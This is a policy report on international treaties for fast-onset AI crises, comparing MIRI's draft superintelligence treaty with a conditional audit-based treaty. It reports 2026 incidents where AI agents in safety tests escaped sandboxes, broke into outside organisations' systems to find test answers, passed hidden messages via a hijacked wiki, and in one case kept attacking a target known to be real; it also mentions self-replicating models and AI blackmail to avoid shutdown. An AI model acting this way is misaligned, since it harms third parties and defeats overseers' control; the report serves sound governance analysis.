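# Binding international agreements for limiting risks from fast-onset AI crises

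## What fast-onset AI crises are and which international rules exist

A fast-onset AI crisis is an emergency in which the failure, misuse or loss of control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes serious harm across borders within hours to weeks of the first signs. As of December 2026, no treaty deals with such emergencies. Some researchers and politicians want states to agree on binding limits on dangerous AI before a crisis happens. Others want a text drafted and ready, because they doubt states will accept limits until something frightens them. Still others expect communication channels between governments, backed by deterrence, to help more than any treaty.

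These emergencies deserve separate treatment because they unfold so quickly. Job loss from AI may eventually hurt more people, but it happens slowly enough for governments to collect data, fight elections over it and negotiate with one another in the meantime. States usually need years to negotiate a treaty, so in an emergency that lasts ten days they will have only what they agreed beforehand and what they can improvise.

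Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about how the US government could prepare for "time-sensitive national security threats" from AI, including loss of control. It is harder to say when an incident becomes an international emergency. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes a sequence of tests. An incident goes straight to the international level if an AI system has helped someone towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone or something has copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a place its developer doesn't control, or if the developer has lost control of the system. Nobody has to confirm harm first. Other incidents reach that level only if they are both severe and spreading across borders.

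Dropping the requirement for confirmed harm seems right for fast-onset crises. "Grave cross-border harm" works well for classifying a crisis afterwards, but it is a poor trigger for action because most of the time for a useful response has passed by the time anyone confirms the harm.

### How quickly a crisis could cross borders

One example of a fast-onset crisis is a cyberattack that spreads by itself. A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, and even ordinary worms spread fast. In May 2017, WannaCry hit computers in about 150 countries over a few days, until a researcher accidentally found a way to shut it off. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm for a test network using AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. The worm plans a separate attack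 on each machine it targets. It runs on freely downloadable models, using the computing power of the machines it has taken over, so no AI company can stop it by refusing requests or closing an account. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes another experiment, in which a downloadable model copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents.

Both results come from tests, and the second used deliberately simple targets, whereas real networks have defenders. But the experiments show that attacking across a border is no harder. A reasonable guess is that such an attack would spread over hours to days, and the affected states may have no company or government to contact.

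A cascading failure can happen without an attacker. Banks, power companies and hospitals increasingly buy AI systems from a handful of suppliers, and if many of them rely on the same model, they can make the same mistake at the same time. The best guide to how fast such a failure could spread is an accident that did not involve advanced AI. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days. An AI failure of this kind could therefore spread worldwide before any ministry had met to discuss it, and switching off the source would not undo the damage.

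In a fast-onset AI crisis, governments would mostly need a list of whom to call and a decision on who is in charge, which they tend not to have. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites work by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007-08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID pandemic. In all three, officials and firms put together their response networks during the crisis. The paper recommends naming a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, which costs little.

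The remaining case is loss of control over a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. He notes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing loss of control but very little about how to respond once it happens. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that laws and company policies increasingly use the phrase, but policymakers lack a shared understanding of what it means.

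The speed of this kind of crisis is the least certain of the three. A model that had copied itself to outside machines might do little for months, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges that present systems may have no lasting drive to replicate. Agents might also work unnoticed inside a company's network for weeks and then do their damage in an afternoon, in which case the crisis would be fast only if measured from when someone noticed it.

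### The agent escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed break-ins that bear on whether a fast-onset crisis would be noticed. All of the break-ins began during safety testing. Companies test how well their models can hack to decide what safeguards the models need, and they run these tests without some of the protections used in the public versions.

OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, announced on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity, and that Hugging Face had independently detected and stopped it in its own systems.

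OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, gives a fuller and less flattering account. Agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving messages for one another in mid-May. In late May an internal team saw some of this, as well as agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance, so OpenAI repaired the damage and restarted the tests. Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

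OpenAI raised the alarm about eight days after the break-in and nearly eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. OpenAI's announcement had prompted it to review 141,006 test runs, and it found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in the earliest case in April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and sent notices to the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to a set-up error. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and they mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One model kept attacking after it had recognised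 that its target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped.

Another case, found by outside researchers, came to light in September. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that OpenAI's agents had spent two months in the spring using an abandoned German-language wiki to pass messages, making about 18,000 posts.

None of these incidents was a fast-onset crisis. The agents took some credentials and a limited amount of private data, and Hugging Face contained its intruders within days, which is some evidence that ordinary defences work. The incidents are stronger evidence that detection is slow. If the first signs of something worse had appeared in the same logs in late May, no government would have known until the weeks in which it might have acted had passed.

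European Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report. The Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, a law for the EU's own market rather than an agreement between states at large. The Act obliges makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and five days for a cybersecurity breach. A worm could spread worldwide in two days, and the deadlines help only if the company notices the incident. The Next Web also points out that strange behaviour without measurable harm, such as the wiki incident, has no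 obvious deadline.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these cases. Its duties apply once a model is on the market, but OpenAI never released the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, and Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

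*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of the incidents from the field that examines how people share information in disasters, attributes the failure partly to organisations having separate procedures and no common standard. It recommends a shared definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of evidence, and agreed terms on which outsiders may examine it. Israeli and Jordanian disaster responders managed something similar across a tense border when they wrote a joint procedure for earthquakes and practised it in a simulation. That precedent is encouraging for agreements on procedures but less so for agreements on limits, since neither side had to give up anything it wanted.

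### What makes an agreement binding

A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the usual steps. Negotiators agree on a text, and governments sign it. Signing usually signals an intention to join and obliges a state only not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Each state then ratifies the treaty by formally declaring its consent to the others, often after a vote at home. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The treaty enters into force once the conditions it sets are met, typically a minimum number of ratifications. From then on, the parties must carry it out in good faith.

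A declaration skips nearly all of this. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from frontier AI. They could do so during a summit because the declaration created no legal duties. A government that ignores a declaration risks embarrassment, but one that breaks a treaty is legally responsible to the other parties, who can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and may in some circumstances suspend their own obligations in response.

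Treaties are legally binding, but no world police force enforces them, and international courts can hear a case only if the states concerned have accepted their jurisdiction. Many treaties also let a party withdraw after giving notice, and some apply provisionally before they enter into force.

### What binds states on AI in December 2026

The only treaty on AI, usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed the EU and 20 states as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 (Council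 of Europe, 2026).

The convention is not yet binding on any party, more than two years after it opened for signature. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. According to the Council of Europe, it then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If four more states had ratified the day after that October listing, the convention would have entered into force on 1 February 2027 at the earliest.

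The convention would do little in a fast crisis anyway. Its parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the drafters deliberately kept these principles general. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do and does not require parties to shut anything down. Article 3 lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, provided these respect international law, and it excludes national defence entirely. Governments increasingly regard frontier models as a security matter, so the exemption could cover the systems that worry people most.

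Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer might argue that the tests of 2026 meet that condition and are therefore covered. Parties also choose how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to these companies, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

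The United Nations has two newer bodies, neither of which can create limits. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. In its first report, published on 1 July 2026, the Panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. The Panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up by resolution and which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue's mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and the outcome was a summary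 by the chairs.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the Panel's report with the message "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the Panel, told UN News (2026) that the problem needs a multilateral solution and that the question was whether member states would act. According to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026), the two leading AI powers so far have little more than an open line between two senior officials for dealing with incidents.

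No treaty limits the development of frontier AI. None restricts the size or capabilities of the models a company may train, or sets security requirements for testing them.

### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

Custom and general principles of law bind states, as treaties do. Custom is what states consistently do out of a sense of legal duty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that custom and general principles already oblige states to regulate AI, even where no treaty requires it.

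Their argument starts from the risk of human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause it, but few put the chance at zero. They then invoke the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law: where harm could be serious or irreversible, states should not delay preventive measures because full scientific certainty is lacking. They hold that this is now a general principle of international law and applies to any existential risk, not just environmental ones. Human rights law adds a duty to act, since it requires states not only to refrain from killing people but also to take steps to protect life against threats from others, including private companies. Together, these premises imply that states must regulate AI before anyone has settled how dangerous it is.

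The argument is weakest on the legal status of precaution. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact contours "remain debated", and the courts have been more cautious than they are. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" towards precaution becoming customary law, which implies that it was not yet customary law. The International Court of Justice, in its 2025 opinion on climate change, treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules.

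The right to life has a firmer legal basis, but it is hard to apply to the two states that matter most, China and the United States. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty in this area, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States has ratified it but has long held that it does not apply outside US territory. On that view, the US government might have a duty to protect its own residents from a runaway AI system but no such duty to people in Brazil.

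A narrower argument would probably do better, at least for fast-onset crises. Under customary law, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. The rule developed around problems such as river pollution, and how far it applies to cyberspace is disputed, but applying it requires neither the precautionary principle nor an estimate of the odds of extinction. How much care is reasonable depends on what the state knows. OpenAI, an American company, has called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and has written that many other models, including open ones, will soon have comparable abilities. A government could have called such an escape speculative in 2024, but the disclosures of 2026 make that difficult.

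Even if the whole argument is accepted, in either version, it gives officials very little they could use during a crisis. A duty to take reasonable care does not specify how much computing power is too much, who may inspect a laboratory, or how many hours a government has to warn its neighbours, so states would still have to negotiate those rules. The United States and China could each say that their existing oversight is reasonable, and a court with jurisdiction over the dispute would need years to decide it. A government that fears a rival will build dangerous AI first could also invoke precaution to argue that slowing down is the reckless choice. The argument is most useful before a crisis, to diplomats who want to answer the claim that regulating AI is purely a matter of national preference.

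## The case for binding limits before a crisis

The strongest reason for agreeing on limits in advance is that some crises might leave nobody able to negotiate afterwards. After WannaCry, governments could repair their computers, hold inquiries and write better rules. If an AI system much more capable than people escaped human control for good, governments would not get a second attempt. They cannot know beforehand which crisis will be like that, so waiting for disasters and learning from them could work several times and then fail permanently.

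Limits also take a long time to put in place, even when states want them. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. The most detailed draft treaty on AI gives states 120 days after its entry into force to find, register and gather their AI chips. If a crisis struck during that period, governments might not know where all the chips were, even with a ratified treaty.

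Each year of delay makes limits harder to impose. Training a frontier model now takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which are hard to hide in large numbers. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and governments may start building secret facilities once they see what is at stake. The biggest change would come when someone trained a dangerous model, because governments would then have to watch everyone who might have a copy instead of only the organisations able to train one.

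This reasoning fits loss of control best. A cyberattack or a shared software failure could do terrible damage without bringing down governments, so the case for early limits on those crises is the usual one, that preventing damage may cost less than repairing it. The reasoning also doesn't settle which limits to adopt, or how much to give up for protection against a danger whose timing is unknown. Two treaty proposals answer those questions very differently.

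### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In November 2025, four of its staff published a complete treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty's fifteen articles are meant to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which the four think could take decades.

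Scher and colleagues start from the argument that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough for the treaty, and they cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. If someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task, 38% of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, while most put it lower.

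Article I forbids each party to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to try to, and requires it to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. It also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return is. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply this definition to a system that does not exist yet, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the numerical training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, this makes the limits much more important than the definition.

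The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. A training run of up to 10²² FLOP needs no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the state must report the run beforehand and open the code and data to a new international technical body. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴. It sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ for further training of existing models. Many of those models are freely downloadable, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but governments may be able to stop anyone from improving them much.

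These ceilings are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, so the draft would outlaw repeating that run. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only above 10²⁵ FLOP, and even then it does not ban the model. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the frontier to leave a margin for better training methods.

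The treaty controls chips so that the operations can be counted. Under Article V, each party has 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone who stayed under the hardware limit could run small experiments, but a banned training run would be very slow. Owners keep their chips. Large data centres stay where they are, but smaller clusters over the limit may have to move into a shared building, where their owners would use them remotely.

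Under other articles, the technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor the use of existing ones. If monitoring could not show what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Tracking is plausible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

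### Compute as a measure of danger

A common objection to all such thresholds is that computation is a poor proxy for danger. A threshold could cover a harmless weather-forecasting model because it is large, yet miss a small model that is very good at breaking into computers. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on freely downloadable models, which the treaty would leave in circulation.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit compute, the number of operations used in training, because it can be estimated in advance. That is a good reason to use compute to decide which projects deserve attention, but a weaker reason to ban all training above a set amount.

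Computation also becomes a less reliable proxy for ability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too few to need a permit. Sudden advances make the problem worse. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

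Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Article VIII covers better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Each would need a national agency to track researchers in neighbouring fields, and penalties strong enough to deter them from doing banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which they think is few enough for governments to keep in touch with a large share of them.

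Restricting research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea", is the most troubling part of the treaty. Publishing an equation could become a crime. The nearest American precedent is a 1946 law that treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never clearly ruled on whether that law violates free speech. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to find. Yet without the research ban, the training limits would lose most of their effect within a few years. A government that finds the ban intolerable should probably regard the training limits as a way to gain time rather than a lasting barrier.

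The treaty would also sacrifice some of AI's benefits. It lets people go on using existing models and allows narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. These exemptions would preserve a good deal, but much of what people hope for from AI depends on general models becoming more capable, which the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss, along with losses to industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead in AI and some danger that authoritarian governments would abuse the monitoring. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than inspections would. This argument will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away would see decades of slower medical research with very little benefit.

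The exemption for existing models also limits how well the treaty would prevent fast-onset crises. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they judged it safe to leave the models of August 2025 running because those models could do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Companies have trained much stronger models since then. Any model released before a treaty takes effect would stay in use, and the treaty would do little about a cyberattack carried out with one.

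### Why the United States and China would lead

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and neither could stop it alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. So the two countries have to act together and then bring in everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' combined influence to be enough for that, since most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with one or both of them.

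The draft makes the two countries the only initial members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus, appoints the head of the technical body and can veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head may change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Keeping the Council small makes quick decisions easier and gives each country some assurance that the other cannot rewrite the rules against it.

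The treaty would be a bad deal for other states. They could suggest amendments and attend review conferences, but the Council could adopt amendments without their agreement. A country such as France or India would give up the right to build its own frontier models under rules that two rivals could change without its vote. French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The treaty would require France to do nearly the opposite. The Council would probably have to use its power to admit new members.

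The Council must also reach consensus before inspectors can visit a suspicious site at short notice, so the United States and China could each block a visit to their own territory. They would then have to rely on their intelligence agencies to watch each other, as they already do. The draft would therefore place its strongest controls on the countries least likely to build superintelligence first.

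Parties could not normally sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states that refuse to join. In a post, MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from those states, and argues that their existing chips would gradually break down or become obsolete. The incentives it proposes for joining include use of the coalition's computing clusters and help with monitoring costs. Parties would forbid their citizens to assist banned work anywhere, so researchers could not escape the ban by moving abroad. A state could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

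Denying chips could work well against a small country for some years. It would work much less well if China stayed out, because China is building its own supply chain. Dealing with outsiders therefore depends on first bringing in both leading powers, which is a harder problem.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Under Article XII, if there is credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, any party may take "Protective Actions" against it, whether or not the target has joined. Parties should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they may sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military means.

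The article sets conditions on the use of force. An action must be necessary and proportionate, and a party must not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the threat is gone. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action, but a state does not have to ask the Council beforehand.

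Scher and colleagues argue that governments that understood the danger would be ready to use force with or without a treaty, and that spelling out the rules strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, presents the treaty as a way to avert war, because inspections and dispute procedures give a worried government alternatives to attacking. This is plausible, since a state that can send inspectors to a data centre has less reason to bomb it.

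The precedents for enforcement are mixed. Scher and colleagues cite two attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States or China would if either broke an AI agreement and had its data centres attacked. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Scher and colleagues hold that superintelligence must not appear even once, and by that standard nuclear non-proliferation has already failed several times.

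The article's legal basis is also doubtful. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments extend the right to imminent attacks, but few would extend it to a danger that might take years to appear. A new treaty cannot change this, because the Charter prevails over other treaties and a state that never joined the new treaty has not consented to it.

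Two details of the draft make escalation more likely than the phrase "last resort" implies. Under the presumption in Article II, an unauthorised training run slightly above the ceiling would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if it were smaller than one DeepSeek completed in 2024. The proportionality requirement should rule out air strikes in such a case, but the state planning the strike would be the first to judge whether it was proportionate. The draft also allows parties to skip the milder steps in emergencies. Sanctions take months to have much effect, so they would be of little use in a fast-onset crisis, and a frightened government would soon be choosing between sabotage, air strikes and doing nothing. A safer version would allow force only in cases that the Council or the Security Council had approved, though a veto could then prevent either body from acting.

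### A treaty that pauses development case by case

In March 2025, eight months before MIRI's draft appeared, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed what they call a conditional AI safety treaty, which would let development continue until someone found a reason to stop it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews earlier proposals and combines the parts the researchers considered most workable. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation. Their proposal is a list of provisions rather than a full legal text, so many details remain open.

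Their treaty also begins with a compute threshold, but crossing it only brings a model under supervision. They don't name a figure. The proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread, which suggests that nobody has a good method for choosing one. They would leave the number, and how to calculate it, to AI safety institutes, the public bodies for testing advanced models that Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries had set up by early 2025. The institutes could revise the threshold and add other measures to it. Scholefield and colleagues call compute thresholds "a necessary if imperfect regulatory tool". An imperfect threshold does less damage here than in MIRI's draft, because a harmless model that crosses it can still go ahead after passing an audit.

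Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit. In the first, safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during its development. They would have access to its inner workings and look for dangerous abilities or signs that people could lose control of it. The second would examine the company's security, including how well it protects the model's weights from theft. The third would examine how the company manages risk, and whether its staff take safety seriously enough to report problems. Accredited private firms could carry out the last two. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much those customers use.

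The institutes would have to be convinced that a model posed no unacceptable risk. If they concluded that it did, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues think it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

Two of these audits look like straightforward improvements. An outside auditor with the right to see incident records might have questioned OpenAI's decision to restart its tests before the Hugging Face break-in. Nuclear power plants already undergo inspections of this kind, which require no agreement about superintelligence.

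Model audits are less dependable, although the power to pause depends mainly on them. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science in which a small change to the wording of a question can alter the result. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Even a clear result may not show what to do, because a model that answers hard questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. An institute might therefore hesitate for weeks over ambiguous findings while the company continued training.

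Testing also carries risks, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. A treaty that required many more tests of unfinished models would need strict rules for the test environments, or the tests could cause the sort of emergency the treaty was meant to prevent.

### What each treaty asks of a state

The two proposals differ most in what activates their strictest duties. Under MIRI's draft, training above the ceiling becomes illegal the day the treaty enters into force, whether or not anyone has seen a dangerous model. Under the conditional treaty, the duty to pause begins when an institute finds an unacceptable risk. Scher and colleagues would object that by then someone has already trained the model, at least in part. Scholefield and colleagues could answer that a ban on all training above a ceiling will stop many harmless projects and that few governments will sign it. Who is right depends on how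 suddenly dangerous abilities appear. Repeated audits should catch abilities that grow gradually across several models, but if they appear in a single jump late in training, only a limit set in advance would help.

The two proposals also put different people in charge. MIRI's draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each medium-sized run, so each country would have a say over the other's laboratories. Under the conditional treaty, the institutes decide and governments enforce their decisions. An institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so the American institute would mostly judge American models and the others would have to accept its findings. That would spare governments the embarrassment of foreign inspectors, but it would leave the decision with an agency whose government might want the model finished. In early 2025 China had no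 official national institute, although outside researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that did similar work between them.

On the first day of MIRI's treaty, the United States would have to halt its most advanced training projects and give up its lead. It would also start registering chips, admitting Chinese inspectors and drafting laws against certain kinds of research. China would accept the same limits and give up its hope of overtaking the United States. A state that joined the conditional treaty would give up some secrecy and speed, but its companies would keep training. Its main sacrifice would come later, if an institute told the government to stop a national champion in the middle of a race. Governments would find that promise easier to make than a commitment to halt immediately, but also easier to break.

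Neither proposal would do much once a crisis had begun. MIRI's draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself, which is quick for diplomacy but slow compared with the spread of a computer worm. Pausing a model's development does not stop copies that have already escaped. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report harmful incidents, but as groundwork for a treaty rather than as one of its provisions. Neither treaty requires states to warn each other that a system has escaped, though this duty would be easy to add to both.

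### The call for red lines

A broader campaign has tried to get agreement on principles before details. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that apply to everyone, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including former heads of state, OpenAI's chief scientist and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

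The organisers give examples of possible red lines but endorse none. Some concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The United States and China have already agreed to leave that decision to humans. Others concern the behaviour or abilities of AI systems, such as the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. Not committing to specific red lines helped the campaign attract people who disagree about much else. It also postponed the hardest decisions, because diplomats would still have to agree on how to tell when a line has been crossed and what each state must do in response.

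The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has come closer to specifying a limit. He told the Human Rights Council in September that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The models that broke into Hugging Face two months earlier met that description. Such a rule is easy to understand and needs no compute threshold. But it takes effect only after an escape, so to be of much use in a fast crisis it would need an automatic consequence, such as a duty to shut the system down and suspend similar tests.

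With less than four weeks left before the deadline, governments have agreed on no such lines. Yet AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the meeting against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance". The centre also noted a deal between the United States and China, limited to AI incidents.

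On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He wants it to include common baselines for frontier systems and independent oversight, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. If governments did as he asked, they would have a framework by late 2027, but it might not prohibit anything.

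The American position is the main obstacle, since both treaties need the United States. Global Times reported that President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Scher and colleagues never expected quick acceptance, and describe a gradual path in which the two powers first make a joint declaration, then exchange information about their largest systems, and only later negotiate limits. MIRI, which wants governments to act before a catastrophe, adds that political will for a policy is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and lists an alarming crisis or near miss among the things that might create it.

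## The case for drafting agreements now and adopting them after a crisis

If governments won't accept limits on AI until something frightens them, someone could at least draft an agreement beforehand. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at the think tank Chatham House proposed this in March 2026, four months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Their paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argues that binding limits on AI are close to impossible under present conditions, but that a serious crisis could briefly change those conditions.

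Proponents of drafting agreements now and adopting them after a crisis call this approach "explicitly second-best". They would prefer states to agree before anyone gets hurt, but they don't expect it. They also decline to say which rules would be good. Their argument is about timing, so someone who wants to ban superintelligence could accept it as readily as someone who only wants a duty to report accidents.

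### Why binding limits look impossible today

The United States can regulate its own companies at any time, so Wilkinson and colleagues think it has no incentive to do so by treaty. For now, it prefers to shield the industry from regulation altogether. China cannot accept inspections that would reveal a model's weights and training methods to outsiders. Both governments think the first to build superintelligence may gain an advantage the other could never match.

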